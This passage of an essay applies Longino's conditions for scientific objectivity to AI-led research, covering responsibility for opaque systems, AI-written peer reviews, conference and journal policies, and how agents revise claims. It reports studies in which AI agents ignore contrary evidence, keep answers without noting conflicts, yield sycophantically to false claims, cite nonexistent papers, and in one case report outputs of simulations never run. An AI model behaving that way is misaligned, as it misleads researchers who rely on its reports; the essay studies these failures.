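One option is to treat the scientist and the system as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Some philosophers allow this only if the human can monitor the system and notice when something goes wrong, which the system's opacity prevents. Andy Clark drops this requirement because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science has stricter standards than everyday life, and that historians, for example, do not accept recollections without question. If the system is instead separate from the scientist, it is a "quasi-agent", which scientists depend on as they would on a colleague even though it cannot answer for its work.

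This doesn't show that AI systems are unreliable, and Koskinen doesn't claim it does. She also accepts that opacity is harmless when a system merely suggests a hypothesis and people justify it by other means. That concession covers more cases now than it did in 2023, when her main examples were simulations and image classifiers. When an agent writes out a proof or the code for a statistical analysis, others can inspect the result, however the agent produced it. In the liver study, her argument therefore applies much more to the scores on the slides than to the statistics.

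### How much understanding responsibility requires

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen asks too much of a person responsible for an AI system, because she seems to require that they fully understand how it works internally. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents are liable for the damage a three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own brains either, so by Koskinen's requirement no scientist could take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

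The example of the child is weak. A parent may have to pay for a broken window but can't necessarily vouch for the child's story about how it broke, and scientists need someone who can vouch for results. The point about researchers' own minds is much better, and it shows that full understanding can't be the requirement.

Peters also notes that many machine learning methods, such as decision trees, are not opaque and often do as well as more complex ones. He worries that Koskinen's view would let AI companies avoid responsibility by saying that nobody can be responsible for a system nobody understands.

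Koskinen answered in May 2024. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her as requiring that someone be able to "describe, upon request, the basis of the classifications used" and explain the criteria for individual cases. She argues that scientists can do this because they can make public everything others need to evaluate a conclusion, whatever went on in their heads. The available methods for explaining an opaque system's outputs provide less. She denies that her view excuses the companies, since developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility.

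Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the plaques she noticed, describe her training and cite her record of accuracy. Developers can use software to give similar reasons by highlighting the features that most influenced a classifier's output. They can then test the explanation, for instance by masking those features to see whether the classifier does worse. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof and recommends using several together. He also denies having said that reliability is enough, and suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

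The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both argue for reasons that other people can check, and they disagree mainly about whether current methods supply them. Whether they do probably depends on what the critic asks. A highlighted image could show that the liver classifier was using scar tissue and not a label from the hospital. It would help much less if the critic asked why the classifier rates a certain amount of scarring as mild.

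*Of opaque oracles*, which used AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, requires less than either of them, since it treats established reliability as enough. But others must still be able to trust that researchers evaluated the system properly. This moves the trust from the people who built the system to the people who tested it. For AlphaFold, the testers include the independent assessors of the CASP contest, so a critic who doubts the test knows whom to ask.

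The paper claims more broadly that dependence on AI raises no new problem for social epistemology. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in believing that deep learning models are reliable, but argues that the principles behind this justification are philosophically new. Someone judging a field doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does need to know whether competent evaluators exist for the kind of output in question. If only the company has tested its classifier on liver slides, the professor has no independent evaluator to point to. If other AI agents did the testing, someone has to be accountable for those agents.

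### Two readings of Longino

Whether AI systems can be parties to criticism also depends on what Longino requires of the parties. On one reading, she requires only that people or systems exchange reasons and that beliefs change as a result. McKenna's summary of her basic idea in *Is knowledge a social phenomenon?* (2022) fits this reading: a hypothesis is justified when it emerges relatively unscathed from social interactions between scientists. If "scientists" can include anything able to criticise, the agents on the liver paper qualify, since they raised an objection, considered it and changed the draft. A population of agents could do the same without any humans.

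The other reading requires members whom others can hold to obligations. Longino's wording supports it, since she describes both uptake and shared standards in terms of what members owe one another. Rolin (2017) similarly argues in *Scientific Community* that mutual epistemic responsibilities unite scientists in a well-designed community. These responsibilities are also moral duties, because fulfilling them shows respect for other people as knowers. Rolin adds that self-interest and personal epistemic goals cannot always explain why scientists behave responsibly. An agent that answers objections only because its current instructions require it would not be a member in this sense.

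Heidari and Mohseni note that AI systems, unlike human members of a scientific community, do not answer to professional norms, have no reputation at stake, and cannot be sanctioned. But communities decide who can be a member, and they have changed their minds about this before. If future systems could take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their claims, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them membership.

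If an owner retrains a system whenever critics find a fault, and the fault never returns, the owner is doing what the duty requires. The system then behaves just as a dutiful member would, which could suggest that the obligations are unnecessary, but critics would have to complain to the owner if the retraining stopped.

The reading that requires obligations fits Longino better, but it can still let AI systems criticise research, because making an objection requires less than answering one. An objection to the liver study is just as sound if a machine produced it, and it can transform the field if the professor has to respond. Longino already lets outsiders use a community's standards to criticise its work. Heidari and Mohseni want criticism after publication to remain human so that people keep understanding science, but Longino's conditions give no ground for ignoring a good objection because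 of its source.

Answering criticism is different, because an agent can concede an error without committing anyone to correct it. A copy of the agent may repeat the error the next day without breaking any promise. The community gets uptake only if someone has a duty to make the correction last, and for now that has to be a person or an organisation.

### Recording who must answer

A judge should therefore write down, for each important claim, which person or body must answer criticism of it. *Foundation models for research* (2025) supports this division of roles. To keep responsibility unambiguous, it uses "trust" only for people and the organisations they operate in, and "reliance" for models and AI agents. Philosophers disagree about whether a research group can itself be a responsible agent, so if the judge names an organisation, it helps to name an office within it too.

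Heidari and Mohseni want a named human to endorse each conclusion for reasons they can state, and to have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. A name alone is too easy to supply. They would use replies to reviewers, talks and examinations, where science already tests people, to check whether the person can answer for the work without AI. This is a sensible middle position between Koskinen and Peters, since the person must give reasons but need not fully explain the machine.

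One claim may need several entries, because different people can answer for different parts of it. If independent pathologists had tested the classifier, the record for the liver study might look like this:

| What a critic might challenge | Who must answer | What they can do if the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's accuracy on slides like these | The pathologists who tested it | Repeat the test or withdraw their endorsement |
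| The line between mild and moderate scarring | Nobody; the company could answer but has no duty to | The company could retrain the classifier |
| The choice of statistical analysis | The professor | Correct or retract the paper |
| The conclusion about the drug | The professor | Correct or retract the paper |

The second row is the most informative. Heidari and Mohseni note that the scientific community's norms do not bind AI companies as they bind its members, even when the companies' own researchers take part in it. The judge should record such a gap as a failure of uptake for that part of the claim, even if the company's software replies to every question.

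The judge should also choose the community before applying the four conditions, and keep to that choice. Otherwise the judge may count the reviewing agents as members when asking how many perspectives have examined the liver paper, then treat them as instruments when asking who must answer for their mistakes. If a field meets the conditions when both humans and AI agents count as members but fails when only humans do, the judge should report both results.

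The record should also include a date, because critics may later have no one to answer them even if the paper hasn't changed. This could happen if the professor retires and nobody takes over the paper, or if the company withdraws the classifier so that no one can test it again.

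## Venues: whether criticism can keep up with output

Suppose a pathologist discovers that the classifier in the liver study mistakes one harmless kind of tissue for scarring. Longino's first condition requires a recognised place for the pathologist to publish this, where people who rely on the classifier will see it. In *Science as Social Knowledge*, Longino also argued that criticism should appear in the same venues as original research and count about as much towards a scientist's career. If a month of checking someone else's classifier does less for the pathologist's career than a month of work on a new paper, she will probably write the new paper.

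A judge can test the condition by asking whether a forum for criticism exists, whether criticism published there earns recognition comparable to new research, and whether enough competent people have time to criticise the volume of new work. A journal that welcomes criticism can still fail the third test if nobody has time to read what it receives. AI puts most pressure on this third test. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that reported more than 400 AI-generated economics papers in two months.

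### What happened at *Organization Science*

The most detailed evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They were the journal's task force on AI, so they could also study rejected papers.

Submissions were 42 per cent higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the earlier period includes a year in which it was already available, and the comparison may understate the growth since its release. The pandemic had raised submissions by only 20 per cent.

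To see how much of this growth involved AI, the task force ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores how AI-written a text appears. Papers with little or no AI writing became less common, and papers with more of it accounted for the growth. By February 2026, most abstracts showed some AI writing. A check of 230 full manuscripts suggested that abstracts are a fair guide to AI writing in full papers overall, though not in any single paper.

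Editors made these decisions on papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did no visible harm. Papers in the 15–30 per cent group were invited to revise slightly more often than those in the lowest group, but the difference could be chance. Papers above 30 per cent did much worse. This doesn't show that AI spoils good papers, because heavier AI use no longer predicted a significantly worse decision when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more. Whatever the cause, editors still have to read weak papers to identify them.

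The papers also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. The formula doesn't measure how good an argument is, but critics need longer to find mistakes in a paper that is hard to follow.

The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. *Organization Science* can therefore keep up with submissions for now, but other journals recruit from the same pool of scholars. Rejected papers also take up reviewers' time at other journals. Of the rejected papers with the highest AI scores, 1.9 per cent (only about eight papers) have already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those with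 the lowest scores.

More than 30 per cent of the journal's reviews now show some AI writing too. The task force compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing emphasized theory more and data less, and they were much harder to read but not noticeably shorter. AI use in reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, and the task force thinks editors were probably ignoring those reviews or relying on the other reviewers.

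The measure of emphasis is crude because it counts words like "mechanism" and "sample" and doesn't distinguish a good objection to the data from a bad one. But if the pattern is real, a paper whose reviewers all rely on AI will get less criticism of its evidence, even with the usual number of reviews.

The study also bears on recognition. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, now 24. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools whose output in those journals rose sharply after the ranking began with 48 that responded less. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the more responsive schools. The task force admits that its measure of incentives is noisy, but the result is what one would expect when a ranking counts papers and gives no credit for reviewing them.

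### AI-written reviews at ICLR

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, and asked for help on social media. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the company behind Pangram then screened all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Pangram classified 15,899 reviews (21 per cent) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

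Pangram sells AI detection, so it has an interest in finding a lot of AI. As a control, it ran its detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and classified none of them as fully AI-generated. As an independent check, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched 159,775 comments by people who had submitted papers to ICLR 2026 and found 58 cases in which someone accused a particular reviewer of using AI to write the review. Pangram had classified 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. Some accusers had pointed to citations of papers that don't exist.

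Estimates of how many peer reviews are AI-generated depend on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) examined reviews of about 600 ICLR papers and classified 5 per cent as fully AI-generated and 61 per cent as human reviews refined by AI. Pangram's detector classified 24 per cent of the same reviews as fully AI-generated. The true proportions are unknown, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. In its tests, Pangram never mistook a purely human review for an AI-generated one, but it often made that mistake with human reviews that AI had polished.

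The 21 per cent is therefore best understood as the share of reviews worded mostly by AI. The share in which AI also supplied the criticism could be much smaller. The difference matters for capacity because a reviewer who reads a paper closely and has AI tidy the report has given the paper real attention, while one who pastes the paper into a chatbot may have given it none. Both reports appear in the conference's records as one review each, so anyone who only counts reviews will overestimate how much attention papers get.

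According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR holds reviewers responsible for their reports and may reject a reviewer's own papers if their report contains false claims or invented references.

### Twice as many papers at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. If each paper gets three reviews, the conference needs 4,995 reviews instead of about 2,400.

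If the 99 members of the program committee wrote every review themselves, each would have to write about 50 instead of about 24. Outside reviewers help, but other conferences want them too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year at ICLR. If the total time spent reviewing for STOC stays the same, each paper gets slightly less than half the attention it used to.

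A journal with no fixed deadline can let papers wait instead, but only up to a point. Bhargava and colleagues model a journal as a queue in which the average time to a decision is 1 divided by the difference between the number of papers it can handle per month and the number that arrive. If a journal that can handle 100 papers a month and receives 80 had the same 22 per cent rise in submissions as *Management Science* had between 2024 and 2025 (from 4,710 to 5,735), it would receive nearly 98 a month, and the average wait would be more than eight times as long. The editor could shorten the queue by having reviewers spend less time on each paper, but the journal would make more mistakes.

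STOC's organisers worry about quality as well as volume. AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, and such authors may be unable to answer basic questions after their talks. The conference therefore adopted these rules for 2027:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions | Leave the committee time for meaningful discussion |
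| All authors must be human, and submissions carry their names | Make authors stand behind their work, and make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
| Authors must post the paper publicly | Discourage unfinished drafts, and let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| An author must explain the paper in a 20–30 minute video | Check that the authors understand the result and can present it |
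| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantive use | Get help with checking and exposition while people keep responsibility for the judgments |
| The first 10–12 pages must explain the main ideas clearly | Spare reviewers from having to reconstruct them |

The limit of five restrains prolific authors but doesn't restrict how many authors submit. The organisers had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions but received more, even with the limit.

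The video is more useful for criticism in Longino's sense, because someone who objects to a proof needs an author who can understand the objection. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. The rule saves time, but a field that used it often would reject some correct and important results because their authors are bad at explaining them.

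Public posting lets anyone read and criticise a submission, even if the committee later rejects it, but STOC keeps the reviews confidential. If a reviewer finds that a proof depends on a doubtful assumption, the authors and the committee learn about it, but a researcher who has already built on the public paper doesn't. Meeting Longino's first condition more fully would mean making at least the substantial objections public too.

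STOC's organisers describe the rules as experiments, and authors will not hear the committee's decisions until 1 February 2027. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is still consulting its community through *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio), which is open until 4 January and covers changes to reviewing and to the format of the conference.

### Whether AI can supply the missing criticism

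Most of STOC's rules ration human attention. The more optimistic response is that AI systems can produce criticism as fast as they produce papers, so a field that doubles its output can double its reviews with little extra effort. The AAAI-26 conference has already added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

The best evidence for this view is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). Critics often compare AI with an ideal human reviewer, and supporters with a tired one. King and Worthington tried to find human reviews close to the ideal, using 124 papers and 134 reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review's quality as high or very high.

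Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In the first, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the second, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5, a model from a different company (OpenAI), compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which. The model first decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, were relevant to the paper. It then compared the two reviews twice, swapping their order the second time, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each.

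King and Worthington found that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the comparison. In a later check, an AI judge that also had the full manuscript preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, and never preferred the human one in both orders of presentation. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. They still ranked higher when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, or rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

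*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz 2026) collects several objections: nearly all the papers were quantitative, an AI model had produced the criteria for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Non-specialists can mistake a fluent criticism for an important one, but their lack of expertise wouldn't explain the lower rate of incorrect claims. Erz himself thinks AI is excellent at reviewing and uses it on his own drafts.

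Other comparisons are less clear. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, and one of 40 cardiology manuscripts, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The *Organization Science* results look worse for AI than any of these, but they reflect whatever the journal's reviewers did with AI, including with much older models. That makes them better evidence of what a venue gets if it leaves AI use to individual reviewers. King and Worthington tested a strong model with careful instructions, so their result is a better guide to what AI reviewing can now achieve.

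A good review of a draft does only part of what Longino wants from criticism. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve their papers and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after revision, or what would happen to a field that switched to AI reviewing. None of their seven areas specifically covers assumptions that a whole field shares. A reviewer could greatly improve the hormone study's statistics and figures without asking whether hormones regulate behaviour. Reviewers that use the same model may also miss the same problems, however many reports they write.

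Somebody also has to decide which objections are right. If STOC generated 4,995 AI reviews overnight and a committee member needed half an hour to assess each one, the work would take about 2,500 hours, or 25 hours per member. The AI reviewers' stated confidence may be little help in choosing which reviews to trust. *Research Analysis* found that all 751 AI reviews it examined gave the maximum confidence of five out of five, even when two reviewers scored the same paper one and six. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers* adds that the AI scores averaged about a point higher than human scores for the same papers.

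Two proposals would have authors do more of the sorting. King and Worthington discuss one in which a journal would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with a letter explaining where they still disagree. Bhargava and colleagues would have the journal run its own AI reviewer before any human reads the paper, and give the author a short right of reply. They also want records of how the AI's errors affect human reviewers, who may anchor on its report. Either arrangement could make good use of scarce reviewers, who would start with an objection and an answer and could concentrate on judging the answer. But authors have an interest in dismissing the most damaging objections, so editors would still need to check some of the cases where authors say the AI is wrong.

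### Venues for AI authors and reviewers

Some researchers have built separate venues for AI-led science. Agents4Science, a conference held in 2025, had AI agents as primary authors and reviewers, with humans as co-authors and co-reviewers. On aiXiv, an open platform, people and AI agents can submit research proposals and papers, review them and revise them in response. Törnberg takes both as demonstrations that agents can act as authors and reviewers, but adds that this doesn't establish which rules should govern them. It also doesn't show that their criticism is good enough for others to rely on.

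Törnberg proposes seven principles for designing such venues:

1. Reciprocity: anyone who uses the shared supply of reviewing must contribute to it.
2. Accountable authority: agents earn editorial power through their record, give reasons for decisions and face independent appeals.
3. Separate functions: reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves.
4. Independence: reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record their views before seeing one another's.
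5. Correction: replications and serious challenges earn rewards alongside new research, and the record shows whether a claim still stands.
6. Human direction: people choose the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue the goals.
7. Adaptation: people compare different rules by experiment and change those that work badly.

The third and fifth would do most to provide better venues in Longino's sense. Journals have limited space and often reject replications and negative results as not exciting enough. If soundness alone decided what entered the record, the pathologist could publish her finding about the classifier even if it interested only a few liver specialists. Rewards for serious challenges would also give her a reason to look for the fault.

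To apply the first principle, Törnberg suggests an "evaluate-to-publish" rule. Operators, the people or organisations running the agents, would earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spend them to submit papers. A paper that needed more evaluation would require more credits. If each paper required three credits and each review earned one, operators would need to have supplied 4,995 reviews to submit 1,665 papers. The supply of reviews would then grow with the number of papers, which neither STOC's limit on submissions nor *Organization Science*'s recruitment can guarantee.

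However, the rule guarantees a number of reviews but not their quality. Apart from the risk of superficial or collusive reviewing, Törnberg warns that the rule could keep newcomers out. One remedy for superficial reviews is to review the reviews, but this uses some of the reviewing capacity that the rule creates. It would work best where checking a review is much quicker than writing one, as when a reviewer points to a faulty line in a proof. It would work less well for an objection to a field's assumptions, which may take longer to assess than the paper itself.

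Törnberg's experimental journal, MoltJournal, implements the first five principles. Agents submit and review through a software interface, under machine-readable rules. Each operator has a persistent identity, and the journal publishes a log of activities and decisions. Törnberg reports no results from it, so the evaluate-to-publish rule remains untested. He suggests several experiments for such journals, including giving agents manuscripts with known errors and comparing how many they find under different rules.

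## Uptake: whether AI systems change their claims for good reasons

If the pathologist publishes her finding that the classifier mistakes harmless tissue for scarring, Longino's second condition, uptake, requires that something change or that somebody explain why it needn't. In AI-led science, uptake can happen in three places. An AI agent can respond within one investigation, for instance by leaving out the affected slides and repeating the liver analysis. The company can respond in the next version of its model, by retraining the classifier. The professor can respond in the published record, by correcting the paper or publishing a defence of it.

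Uptake in one place doesn't guarantee it in another, so a judge has to check all three. The agent could concede the point and redo the analysis correctly while the old paper stays online. The company could repair the classifier without telling anyone who had relied on the earlier scores.

### Answering critics and giving way to them

Longino's uptake condition applies to critics as well as the people they criticise, who may defend a claim instead of changing it. *Defend* (2026), which presents a tool for drafting authors' replies to reviewers, lists clarifying, correcting, justifying and conceding as possible responses. An author who justifies a sound method to a mistaken reviewer meets the condition as fully as one who corrects an error.

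AI reviewers can fail the critic's half of the condition. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two AI referees real submissions to the ICLR conference and found that the referees yielded to confident replies that contained no evidence. Such exchanges end in agreement without anyone answering the objection. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement where one AI agent proposes a weakness in a paper and another defends the paper with evidence from its text. They stop when the first agent can't counter a well-supported reply, when they agree that the objection is partly right, or after three rounds. This is close to the two-way exchange Longino has in mind, at least if the agents run on different models.

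A system that revises a claim because the critic insisted has not shown uptake either, since it would have revised the claim just as readily for a bad criticism. A single revision doesn't show whether the critic's reasons or the pressure caused it. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two by using four versions of each scenario. If the question is whether a patient should receive antibiotics, one version adds a relevant medical fact, another adds a person who wants the prescription but offers no new fact, a third adds both, and a fourth adds neither. Comparing the answers shows how much the fact and the person each influenced the model.

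In the small models tested, the size of these effects often depended on the wording of the comparison versions and of the request for an answer. Telling a model to resist pressure also sometimes made it move away from whatever answer the person wanted. Such a model would look independent in a test that counted only how often it gave way, but the pressure would still be influencing its answer.

### What agents do with contrary evidence

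An agent's own experiments can count against its claims before anyone else objects. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. It tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two kinds of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and see the results. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for colour changes.

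They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' traces, or step-by-step records, as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. On 25 traces that human experts also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7 per cent of the time. In 68 per cent of the sampled traces, the agent got a result and carried on without using it. It revised a belief after a refutation in 26 per cent, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

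These figures count traces, not pieces of evidence, so a trace in which an agent used 39 results and ignored one would count among the 68 per cent. Agents ignored evidence most often (in 82 per cent of traces) in tasks with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, where an unused result may do no harm. The figure was 60 per cent in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Some runs may never have produced a refutation, so the 26 per cent does not mean that agents kept 74 per cent of their refuted hypotheses. The 53 per cent of traces in which an agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it are harder to excuse.

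Changing the scaffold made little difference. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with routine procedures, but on tasks that required more reasoning about evidence, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current agents may do better. Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, and they changed the evidence rather than interpreting the agents' reasoning. They used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that lacked the evidence for the correct answer and another that supported a different answer.

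They count a correct answer as evidence-grounded only if the agent also passes two further tests. When the evidence is missing, the agent must change its answer or report that the data can't support one. When the evidence points the other way, it must switch to the newly supported answer. The main results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Correct and evidence-grounded |
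|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 35 |

On average, the Claude agents were 95 per cent accurate, but 41 per cent by the stricter measure. In one run, an agent looked for the gene PECAM1, noticed it was missing from the dataset, and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the evidence supported a different answer, the Claude agents followed the evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

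The format of the questions explains some of this. An agent choosing from a list can rule out the other options even when the evidence for the right one has been withdrawn. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the Claude agents' credit for the old answer on withdrawn evidence fell by more than half.

Keeping the original answer can also be rational. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that a certain gene marks a type of cell, and then sees data that would be ten times more probable if a different gene did. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, its odds should fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, so it should still think its first answer about 66 per cent likely. A biologist in that position might suspect a mix-up in the data, and under Longino's condition she could keep her answer if she said so. But in most of the runs where the agent kept its original answer,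 it never mentioned a conflict, so a critic would have no explanation to reply to.

### Why agents that can update often don't

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can compute Bayesian posteriors almost exactly. A posterior is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. It is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

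The main test used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior probability of each class and the exact probabilities that governed the experiments. It then chose experiments, saw the results and stated its new probabilities. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B identified the right class as accurately as a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly. With reasoning switched off, every model's probabilities were far from correct after a few experiments. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the right answer.

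All three findings can hold because the tasks differ. Filbry and colleagues gave their models a complete list of hypotheses, a prior, the means to calculate every likelihood, and an instruction to update. An agent identifying ions has to think of the hypotheses itself, notice that a result bears on one of them, and work out how strongly. In Longino's terms, the likelihoods contain the background assumptions that make data count as evidence. The protein test therefore shows that models can draw the right conclusion from given assumptions, which is a different skill from recognising that the assumptions need to change.

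The invented proteins also gave the models no prior knowledge to fall back on. Zhang and Li tested the effect of prior knowledge by replacing the gene names in ten of their questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, while accuracy with data barely changed. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. They could already analyse the data, but what they remembered about the genes had probably been overriding the analysis. Hiding the names also removes other cues, so this may not be the whole explanation.

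*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that every model tested became more confident after supporting evidence and less confident after refuting evidence, but that the size of the change differed substantially between models. Two agents could therefore both become less confident in a hypothesis after the same experiment, yet only one might give it up.

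One remedy is to have agents write down their probabilities for rival hypotheses and keep them updated, which Filbry and colleagues recommend partly so that people can inspect them. The record would be more useful for criticism if it included likelihoods. The agent on the liver study would then have to state how probable the classifier's scores would be if the drug did nothing, and the pathologist could object that the agent's figure assumes the classifier recognises scar tissue.

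### Mistaken objections

Many models abandon correct answers when someone objects, which is the opposite fault from ignoring criticism. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually attribute it to training that rewards a model for pleasing its users. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much of it is a crude form of learning from whatever appears in the prompt. In their experiments, models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. They followed false claims from apparently reliable sources more often than those from the user.

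Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted suggestions overall. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. When the suggestions came from users, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When they came from a source such as a textbook or an expert, Opus adopted 27 per cent and Sonnet 98 per cent. A model's resistance to users can therefore be part of a general reluctance to change its answers. Because the rates combine right and wrong suggestions, we can't use them to determine which model is better at telling the two apart.

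Bad arguments seem to mislead models more than bare assertions do. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of presenting models with a wrong suggestion. Two of them reduced average performance by 11 and 7 per cent. The third, which presented another model's mistaken solution with its reasoning, reduced performance by 34 per cent. AI-led science will produce many objections of this third kind, since AI reviewers argue fluently even when they are wrong.

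Even an objection that gives no reasons can be useful if it makes a model check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (short pieces of text) in reply, it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 per cent and abandoned 13.6 per cent, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning helps models keep correct answers more than wrong ones, though they still abandon some correct answers.

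Lee also works out when such a challenge improves accuracy. If a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if it was initially below *c* / (*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B with long replies had an initial accuracy of 66 per cent, below its threshold of about 76 per cent. A model that was already 95 per cent accurate would benefit only if *c* were more than 19 times *k*. So repeatedly asking a strong system whether it is sure may make its results worse, and critics of such a system need to supply reasons.

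### A test with valid and invalid criticisms

A judge can measure both faults together by giving a system valid and invalid criticisms and comparing how often it revises its claims. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose specialists write 100 criticisms of each kind:

| System | Revises after valid criticism | Revises after invalid criticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10 points |
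| B | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 55 points |

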